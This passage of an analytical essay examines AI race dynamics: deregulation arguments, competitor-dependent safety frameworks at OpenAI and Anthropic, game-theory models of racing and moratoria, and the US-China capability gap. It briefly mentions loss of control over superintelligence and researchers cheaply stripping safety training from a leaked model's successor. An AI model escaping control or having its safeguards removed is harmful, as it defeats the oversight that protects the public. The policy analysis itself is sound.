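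They don't propose a threshold for AI, and they think a society could take years or decades to agree on one. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could reasonably object that this is too slow, but nobody needs an exact threshold to see that some risks are far above it. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone over ten years exposes each person to a risk of about 1 per cent a year, which is 100 times Starr's upper limit for nuclear power.

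### Three assumptions behind deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first and asks whether abandoning regulation would improve it. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could, so a country should win first and "tidy up later". Abiri thinks this makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

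1. **Durable lead.** A short burst of speed produces an advantage that rivals can't quickly erase.
2. **Low drag.** Regulation slows developers enough to matter, so removing it speeds them up a good deal. (Abiri's name is confusing, because the assumption is that regulation causes a lot of drag and that removing it leaves little.)
3. **Net strategic benefit.** Being first adds more to a country's security than hasty and lightly regulated development takes away.

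Against the first, he cites benchmarks on which the gap between American and Chinese models nearly closed in about a year. If that is typical, a country would give up lasting protection for a temporary advantage.

Abiri answers the second with examples of regulation that became faster when governments designed it well. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years, although the agency was approving more drugs. A British scheme that lets financial companies test products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent. China regulates its developers too, and Baidu had to wait about six months for a security assessment before it could release its chatbot. Abiri admits that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008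 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

These examples show that a good review is faster than a bad one, but even a good review takes time. Ten months is quick for a drug review but longer than the six months Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused.

However, if a rival can catch up in six months, so can a country that has fallen behind. Losing the lead for a while is a disaster only if even a short lead can be decisive. Abiri's opponents therefore have to believe both that a safety review could erase a country's lead and that such a lead could settle the contest. Both could be true if recursive self-improvement takes off, but without something like that, the case for removing regulation is weak.

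Against the third assumption, Abiri argues that an unregulated race spreads the dangers it is meant to prevent. In the near term these include cyberattacks and disinformation, followed by models that could help small groups make biological weapons. In the longer term, somebody might release an AGI that nobody can recall, leaving no chance to correct the mistake. Abiri also doubts that democracies can make the world safe by building AGI first. The weights of Meta's Llama model leaked in 2023, and researchers later found that they could cheaply remove the safety training from its successor. An authoritarian government could do the same to a careful developer's AGI if it stole the weights.

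He answers the claim that safety researchers need unrestricted access to the newest models by citing the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, agreed on containment rules and went back to work, without any documented harm to public health. The precedent is encouraging, though the biologists weren't racing a hostile state.

The Trump administration's policy is much closer to the Regulation Sacrifice than Amodei's is, because Amodei wants to combine a lead with regulation. But Abiri includes Anthropic among the companies that use the language of a race. In 2025 Anthropic asked the government to find and remove regulatory barriers to "rapid AI deployment".

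### Safety policies that depend on competitors

AI companies apply the same reasoning to one another. Most leading companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the protections they will add as their models become more dangerous. At OpenAI and Anthropic, those protections depend partly on what competitors do.

In a section on marginal risk, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its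 approach to the most serious risks.

The clause makes some sense for misuse. If people can already get help with a biological weapon from a competitor's model, a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a competitor's dangerous model doesn't make OpenAI's any safer. If each model had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19 per cent. Yet the clause also covers models that can improve themselves, for which loss of control is one of the main fears.

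OpenAI's conditions would stop two companies from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. But every other company could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. The test of overall risk has a similar weakness. If ten companies each added half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each might decide that its own contribution wasn't meaningful, although together they would have added about five points.

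Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was closer to ordinary safety reasoning. In it, the company promised to stop training or deploying more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the change that the thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models came out before such studies could finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had become more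 interested in competitiveness. It also doubted that any company could provide the strongest protections alone. The RAND Corporation had described its highest security level, designed to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

None of these reasons requires a comparison with competitors. They are difficulties with the ordinary method. Under that method, a builder who can't show that the risk is low enough doesn't build, which is a simple but expensive answer to the first difficulty. Anthropic took extra precautions when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, but it was no longer willing to promise that it would stop.

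Anthropic's main reason does depend on competitors. In the July revision of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It says that if one paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told *TIME*, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

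The old promise was never absolute. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The 2026 version therefore mainly changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future protections, which it could weaken if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change didn't remove any protections already in place.

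In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers create, it must explain the comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When a decision relies heavily on that argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

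Anthropic also commits to delay if it has built, or is about to build, a model that can do the work of a large team of top researchers, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will wait until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. This puts into writing the claim that a leader can use its lead for safety. But the commitment also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the model is no safer. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

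Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, but came to think that honesty was better than leaving in place a promise the company would probably break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could mean a costly pause. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own policies, and they think a real pause would alarm governments more than a report of unacceptable risk from a company that carries on. They add that, by Anthropic's own logic, it should be campaigning harder for regulation. Amodei's plan for pacing, published seven months later, is a step towards that.

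### When comparing with a rival makes sense

The best reply to all this criticism is that nobody can choose zero risk. If others are going to build dangerous AI anyway, a developer that holds back is responsible for the world that results, which might be worse. Doctors reason this way when they perform an operation that kills one patient in ten to treat a disease that would kill five in ten. Starr's method also allows for comparisons, since the risk a society will tolerate depends partly on the benefits. A government could count protection from a hostile superintelligence as a very large benefit.

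The reply works if the rival's project is real, near and more dangerous, and if going first would stop it. The simple formula above leaves out the last condition. An operation is worthwhile because it removes the disease, but building a superintelligence may leave the rival's project unaffected.

Suppose a developer's own system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 30 per cent chance. If the two dangers are independent, the results depend heavily on how the rival behaves:

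| | Chance the rival builds if the developer waits | Chance the rival builds if the developer goes first | Total risk if the developer waits | Total risk if the developer goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Going first stops the rival** | 90% | 10% | 27% | 13% |
| **Going first doesn't stop the rival** | 90% | 90% | 27% | 34% |
| **The rival was unlikely to build** | 30% | 10% | 9% | 13% |
| **The rival builds because the developer does** | 30% | 90% | 9% | 34% |

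Racing reduces the risk only in the first row, even though the rival's system is three times as dangerous in every row. The case for racing also depends on how far behind the rival is. If it is years behind, the developer loses little by waiting a few months to make its own system safer.

It is hard to know at the time which row applies. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, and in 1942 that fear was reasonable. But Germany gave up a full-scale effort to build a bomb that same year, and by late 1944 Allied investigators had found good evidence of this. The project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left it for that reason. Anthropic's case is even less certain. The company says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others press ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen", but it changed its policy because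 it thought this was likely enough to prepare for.

The last row of the table shows how the argument for racing can add competitors to the race. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI, partly over safety concerns, and founded Anthropic. Each founder may have been right about the others, but the result was three leading companies racing each other where there might have been one.

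Governments can do the same to each other. Abiri notes that OpenAI warned Washington in 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", while a Chinese ambassador had accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. China dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules for generative AI, and some scholars think competition partly explains its leniency. This is the security dilemma again, made worse because each side tends to believe it is the more careful one. If two developers each put their own risk at 10 per cent and the other's at 30, both will conclude that they should go first, even though at least one of them is wrong about the risks.

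One way to limit this, suggested by Compton's memoir, is to set a maximum risk that applies however frightening the rival is. With a limit of 1 per cent, a developer could still build a system with a 0.5 per cent risk to forestall a much more dangerous one, but it couldn't build one with a 10 per cent risk. The limit would also forbid racing in the first row of the table, even though going first there cuts the total risk by about half.

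## Whether each side gains by racing: the game-theory models

A government that compares its own risk with a rival's usually treats the rival's behaviour as a fixed probability. But the rival is making the same comparison, and its conclusion depends on what it expects the first government to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on each other in this way. Its basic idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

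In a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both sides to race, although both would be better off if neither did. A trust dilemma has two equilibria, one in which both sides race and one in which both hold back. Which one results depends on what each side expects the other to do.

### Cutting corners to finish first

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

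A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers each get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum capability µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That makes little difference if µ is 10, but if µ is close to 0, the most reckless team wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

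In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make everyone less careful.

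If each team knows its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk. If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the best two matters. The best team then sets its safety at that gap divided by e, which is just enough to make it pointless for the second team to cut corners to overtake it. With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
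|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With µ (the importance of capability) at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

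Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble that a team without this knowledge lacks. This result depends partly on the model's rule that the team with the highest score always wins. If a small lead only improved a team's odds of winning, the race would usually be safer when teams knew each other's capabilities than when they knew only their own, because some would find that they were far apart and compete less. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

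The full-information case supports part of the argument for a capability lead. A leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is, and it takes all of them once its lead reaches e. But the leader in the model gains nothing by finishing early, so it uses its whole lead for safety, which a company with investors might not do.

### When the laggard is the danger

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that whether a close race is the most dangerous kind depends on how hostile the two sides are and how capable the laggard is.

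In one model, two states learn about a technology over time, passing through three levels of knowledge at random intervals. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which harms both states and is always worse than losing. At the third level a state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

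A laggard that is far behind gives up, because even a reckless attempt would probably fail. One that is closer behind and dreads losing may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it caught up, the danger would fall, because it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. Stafford and colleagues compare this with a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and runners far behind have no hope, but a runner slightly behind may see a shortcut across the grass as the only chance of winning.

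They multiply enmity by the effectiveness of the laggard's current technology. If the product is very small, nobody takes any risk. If it is middling, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. If it is large, a gap is more dangerous than a tie. (This holds for certain ranges of the other numbers, though it also survived most of the variations they tried.)

This means that widening America's lead over China could either reduce the danger or increase it. Export controls might leave China too far behind to bother racing, or just far enough behind to be desperate. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model to decide whom to help or hinder. They would rather reduce enmity, since greater enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

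They also found that making a technology safer can raise the overall risk of disaster, because states become more willing to use it. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if each use carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both use only the weaker version. Research that cut the risk of each use from 21 per cent to 16 would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This complicates the proposal by Rendall and colleagues that a country should give away its safety research. Sharing it is more likely to help when enmity is high, because the rivals may already be using the most dangerous version.

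In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain that might prevent a race altogether. The laggard gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares different discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcement, but when the prize for being ahead is large, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

### The trust dilemma

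Other models address whether states should race at all. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as they say supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that on these assumptions a race threatens even the winner's survival, through war, loss of control or the collapse of democracy at home.

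Each state would then prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. They illustrate this with the following payoffs to one state, where higher is better:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table fits their own definition of a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair.)

If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10 and racing only 2. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. But the threshold is this low mostly because mutual restraint is valued at 10. If it were valued at 3, each state would have to think its rival more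 likely than not to hold back.

A second example shows how a state could choose to race even though it fears extinction. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, so a Chinese superintelligence would be a complete disaster whether or not China could control it. The United States therefore builds, because building carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20 per cent risk.

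The decision depends on the 20 per cent chance that China builds. If the United States came to believe the chance was below 10 per cent, it would do better to hold back, even if it cared only about Americans. China could reason in the same way.

The weak point is the assumption that states mainly want to survive. A government that wanted to dominate others, or that expected superintelligence to make its people rich, might prefer building it alone to mutual restraint. That preference would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. The Trump administration talks about setting global standards and winning, so it seems to want more than survival.

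*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out how dangerous superintelligence has to be for restraint to be stable. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from losing control, and p the chance of losing control. If neither side builds, nothing changes and both get 0. Building alone pays (1 − p)W − pD on average, which is negative when

p > W / (W + D)

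The crossover value of p is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad, and 50 per cent if the two are equal.

This formula leaves out how bad it is to lose the race, because a state deciding whether to break an agreement that its rival is keeping isn't about to lose. But how bad losing is does affect how sure each state must be that the other will keep the agreement. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If disaster is nine times as bad as losing, a state facing a 20 per cent chance of losing control should hold back if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will too. If the chance of losing control were exactly 10 per cent, it would have to be certain.

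Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, reach a similar condition. Each of two countries develops AGI at a normal pace or speeds up. The first to finish gets A and the second B. A country at the normal pace has a chance x, less than one half, of beating one that speeds up. If either speeds up, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

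(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by speeding up alone. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that keeps to the normal pace wins 30 per cent of the time against one that speeds up. The expected gain is then 1.6. If the expected loss from the added danger is greater than 1.6, a country does best to keep to the normal pace when the other does too.

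In both the LessWrong post and the RAND study, a country's best response to a rival that races is to race too, however great the danger. Both assume that two racers create no more risk than one, so a country that drops out gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

### When a moratorium serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and find that a state may sometimes do best by pausing, even while its rival races.

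The model has two states, a front-runner and a laggard. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses makes its system completely safe but loses some speed. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, and both sides lose C in a catastrophe. W runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

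If both states make the same choice, the front-runner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. The smaller σ is, the more reliably a lead, or a burst of speed, decides the race. With σ at 0.1, a state that races against an equally capable state that has paused wins 82 per cent of the time.

Roussel and colleagues compare what each state gains from racing and pausing, and find four possible "worlds":

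- **Safe harmony.** Both pause, because catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth it.
- **Trust.** Both prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. This is the trust dilemma.
- **Preemption.** Both race. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- **Subversion.** The front-runner pauses because it is afraid of a catastrophe and still has a good chance of winning, while the laggard races to overtake it.

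A mutual moratorium is stable if neither state would gain by breaking it, which requires each of them to satisfy

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × (the rival's chance of winning) − 1

The laggard's rival is more likely to win, so the laggard is harder to satisfy. For two equally capable states, the model gives these boundaries, with C measured in multiples of the value of a safe win:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Trust dilemma if C is between | Both pause if C is above |
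|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

In the top row, a government would pause whatever its rival did if it thought a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a safe win would be good. With more uncertainty or a smaller prize, restraint becomes possible at a lower C.

Subversion, in which the front-runner pauses while the laggard races, requires a clear leader. With Δ at 0.2 and the numbers in the top row, the front-runner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, it pauses even though the laggard's racing cuts its chance of winning to 62 per cent. In the model, the front-runner knowingly chooses this outcome, which critics of a unilateral slowdown worry about, because racing would be worse for it.

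The "moratorium" in this model is much milder than the one MIRI wants. Both states are still moving towards superintelligence, and one of them eventually builds it without risk. If careful development carried some danger, pausing would be worth less as a way of winning safely. The 15 per cent is also a rough figure. It draws on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, but those researchers weren't estimating how much a race adds to the danger.

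Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite the open letters and polls of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the safety institutes that followed. The model, though, depends on the decision-maker's own view of C. Most of this evidence about governments predates Trump's second term, and Trump has since rejected a slowdown.

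### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the same race can turn into several different games. Each state values a disaster at 0, a superintelligence controlled by itself at 1, one controlled by its rival at 1 − e, and mutual restraint at b. If both states race, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner keeps control with probability q, so each state's expected payoff is q(1 − e/2). If only one state builds, it can take more care and keeps control with a higher probability, Q. Its expected payoff is then Q, and the other state's is Q(1 − e).

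Let e be 0.5, q be 0.6 and Q be 0.8. One state's payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | b | 0.40 |
| **State builds** | 0.80 | 0.45 |

If its rival builds, a state does slightly better by building too. If the rival holds back, the better choice depends on b, the payoff each state gets when both hold back. Mutual restraint is stable if b is at least 0.8. If b is 0.7, each state would rather build alone, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and get 0.45 instead of 0.7.

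If b is 0.9, the game is a trust dilemma, and a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. If b falls to 0.82, restraint is still stable, but each state has to be more than 71 per cent sure that the other will hold back.

If the rivals dislike each other less, so that e is 0.2, abstaining while the rival builds yields 0.64 and racing yields only 0.54. A state that can tolerate its rival's victory does better to let the rival finish carefully than to make it hurry. If b is still 0.7, the game becomes chicken, in which each state would like to be the only builder but would rather give way than race. If b is 0.9, each holds back whatever it expects the other to do. With these values of q and Q, a state whose rival is building does better to abstain than to race once e falls below 0.4.

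Abraham and colleagues think a game of chicken is unrealistic for AGI. In their model, it could arise only if speeding up made a country less likely to win, if coming second was better than coming first, or if the added danger was a benefit. Chicken arises here because competition itself makes the winner less likely to keep control.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, contrary to the more hopeful models, that states will race however large the catastrophe would be. It argues that a state that waits will suffer from the first mover's catastrophe anyway, so the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between racing and waiting. The same thing happens in the example if Q equals q. Racing against a builder is then better than abstaining whenever e is above 0, because the danger is the same either way and only the racer can win. Whether a state gains by racing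 therefore depends largely on whether its restraint would lead the other to be more careful.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as one player, but the United States has several companies racing one another, so its developers might cut corners even if China held back completely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for rewards, harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. Removing the rivals would eliminate only the last of these, so a company with no competitors could still go faster than the public would want.

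The models also leave out domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also plays a game against the other party, with an election every four years. A policy that is rational for the country over decades may be bad for the government that has to adopt it.

The models also usually assign both sides the same chance of keeping control, although experts disagree widely about it. In the worked example with b at 0.8, a state that thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of keeping control if it builds alone will break an agreement, while one that thinks the chance is 60 per cent would honour it. But the more worried state may also race once it expects the other to build, so one confident government can be enough to start a race.

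In most of the models, the players choose only once. Real governments can watch each other and respond, and in ordinary repeated games the threat of future retaliation can keep both sides cooperating. Abraham and colleagues point out that this works less well for AGI, because the game ends when somebody builds it. In their repeated version, countries also earn something each round from ordinary progress in AI. The threat of losing those earnings supports restraint only while AGI seems some way off, and only if joint restraint yields more in the meantime than joint acceleration. The second condition may not hold if companies earn more by speeding up.

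Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repeated play. In a series of models of the United States and China that allow sabotage, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes both make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

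A state also has more to gain from breaking an agreement if its rival would be slow to notice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state deciding whether to break an agreement worth 1 to it. Suppose winning the resulting race would be worth 2, losing would be worth nothing, and the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the rival notices at once, the state wins about half the time and its expected payoff is 0.8, so it keeps the agreement. If the state can build a secret lead that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent, its expected payoff is 1.44, so it cheats.

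Finally, in most of the models each side can only race or hold back, whereas Amodei and others propose something in between. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. Once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits, and the chance of this can grow as the gap widens.

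The companies in the model care only about profit, yet they sometimes hold back. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint, or pacing, is not. If the danger is moderate, both are. If it is high, only pacing is. When one company is ahead under pacing, it may stop and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up, while the company behind keeps racing. When the companies are level with each other and with safety research, they advance together at the speed of safety research.

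Suppose each year of racing by two companies would raise their profits by about 20 per cent, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Both then do better by pacing together than by racing each other when the risk of disaster while racing is more than about 10 per cent a year. They may still race if each expects the other to, because racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research is very fast. Pacing is harder to sustain if the companies can hide their best models for a while before releasing them, because each could build a larger lead before the other responded.

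*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a similar problem when companies can't see clearly what their rivals are doing. When the risk is high compared with profits, companies want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. Without a clear view of the others, each keeps going in the hope that another will stop first, and the race becomes a war of attrition.

### The beliefs that decide the result

An agreement depends first on how mutual restraint compares with building alone, and people disagree about the value of both. Someone who is confident of controlling superintelligence will put Q close to 1, and would accept restraint only if it were almost as good as success. Restraint also delays any medical and economic benefits. A commenter on the LessWrong post observed that getting superintelligence soon might let a leader live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might race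 even when the country would do better to wait.

If the rival will build anyway, the harm from losing matters more. Aschenbrenner thinks that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently, which puts e close to 1. At that value, racing against a builder beats abstaining, however dangerous the race. He also thinks an arms-control agreement would be "extremely unstable" because either side could easily break out of it, so he would put little trust in a rival's promise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would let anyone dominate, which implies a lower e and makes it more reasonable to let a rival go first.

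MIRI's researchers think that anyone who builds superintelligence soon will probably lose control of it. If Q is 0.1 and q is 0.05, mutual restraint is stable as long as it is worth at least a tenth as much as controlled superintelligence. But if the rival builds anyway and e is 0.5, abstaining is worth 0.05 and racing just under 0.04, so the state's choice about its own AI makes little difference. Those beliefs help explain why MIRI's draft treaty lets its members disrupt other people's projects.

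## Whether a lead lasts and whether its holder uses it for safety

The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model uses its whole lead for precautions. A real leader may not, and its lead may also shrink for reasons unrelated to safety. So whether a lead provides time for safety depends on how long it lasts and how its holder uses it. By December 2026 there was some evidence on both.

### How far ahead the United States is

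The United States is only slightly ahead of China on test scores. Abiri relies on Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. The gap seems to have stopped closing since then. At the earlier rate, China would have drawn level about four months later, but *US vs China*, an anonymous online dashboard, reports a gap of 2.7 percentage points from the 2026 edition of the index.

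The newer figure draws on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. On everyday questions, voters may not be able to tell two good answers apart, even if one model is far better at hacking or at AI research. Exam scores can also understate a lead when both models get close to full marks. If one model improves from 90 to 99 out of 100 and another from 81 to 97, the gap shrinks from nine points to two, but the weaker model goes from making about twice as many mistakes as the stronger one to making three times as many.

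Public scores also leave out unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, lists three that Anthropic has kept in-house. Anthropic rates its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, scores 179.4. The in-house models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The best Claude available to the public in November was therefore about as capable as what Anthropic had in-house two or three months earlier. Unreleased models make the American lead hard to measure from public scores, but they don't necessarily make it longer, because Chinese companies may hold models back too.

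*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. Scher and colleagues estimated six months in 2025, which is at the bottom of the six-to-twelve-month range.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing single sites makes China look weaker than it is. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. This ratio of about seven to one is close to Parrack's nine to one, but it reflects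 only where the chips are, and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries.

A country with a seventh of its rival's computing power should be more than six to twelve months behind. At the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that MIRI's researchers cite, it would need about 21 months of progress to match what the rival can do today. Chinese developers might be using their chips more efficiently or concentrating them on the few models that people compare, and they might also be getting a good deal of help from American work.

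### What shortens a lead

Some of the advances that help trailing developers catch up are public. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination they could make of published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Because the designs and data were public, a developer in Beijing could have used them as soon as one in San Francisco. The experiments used at most a ten-millionth of the computation in a training run of 10^26 operations, so the proportions may be different for frontier models.

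Distillation gives a follower part of what the leader's model has learned, while theft or an open-weight release gives it the whole model. All three work only on a model that already exists, so they help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. But if the follower is never more than a few months behind, the leader has at most that long to work on safety before the follower catches up.

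Algorithmic progress shortens a lead by reducing the number of chips a follower needs. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that people often overestimate how much computing it takes to train the company's models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

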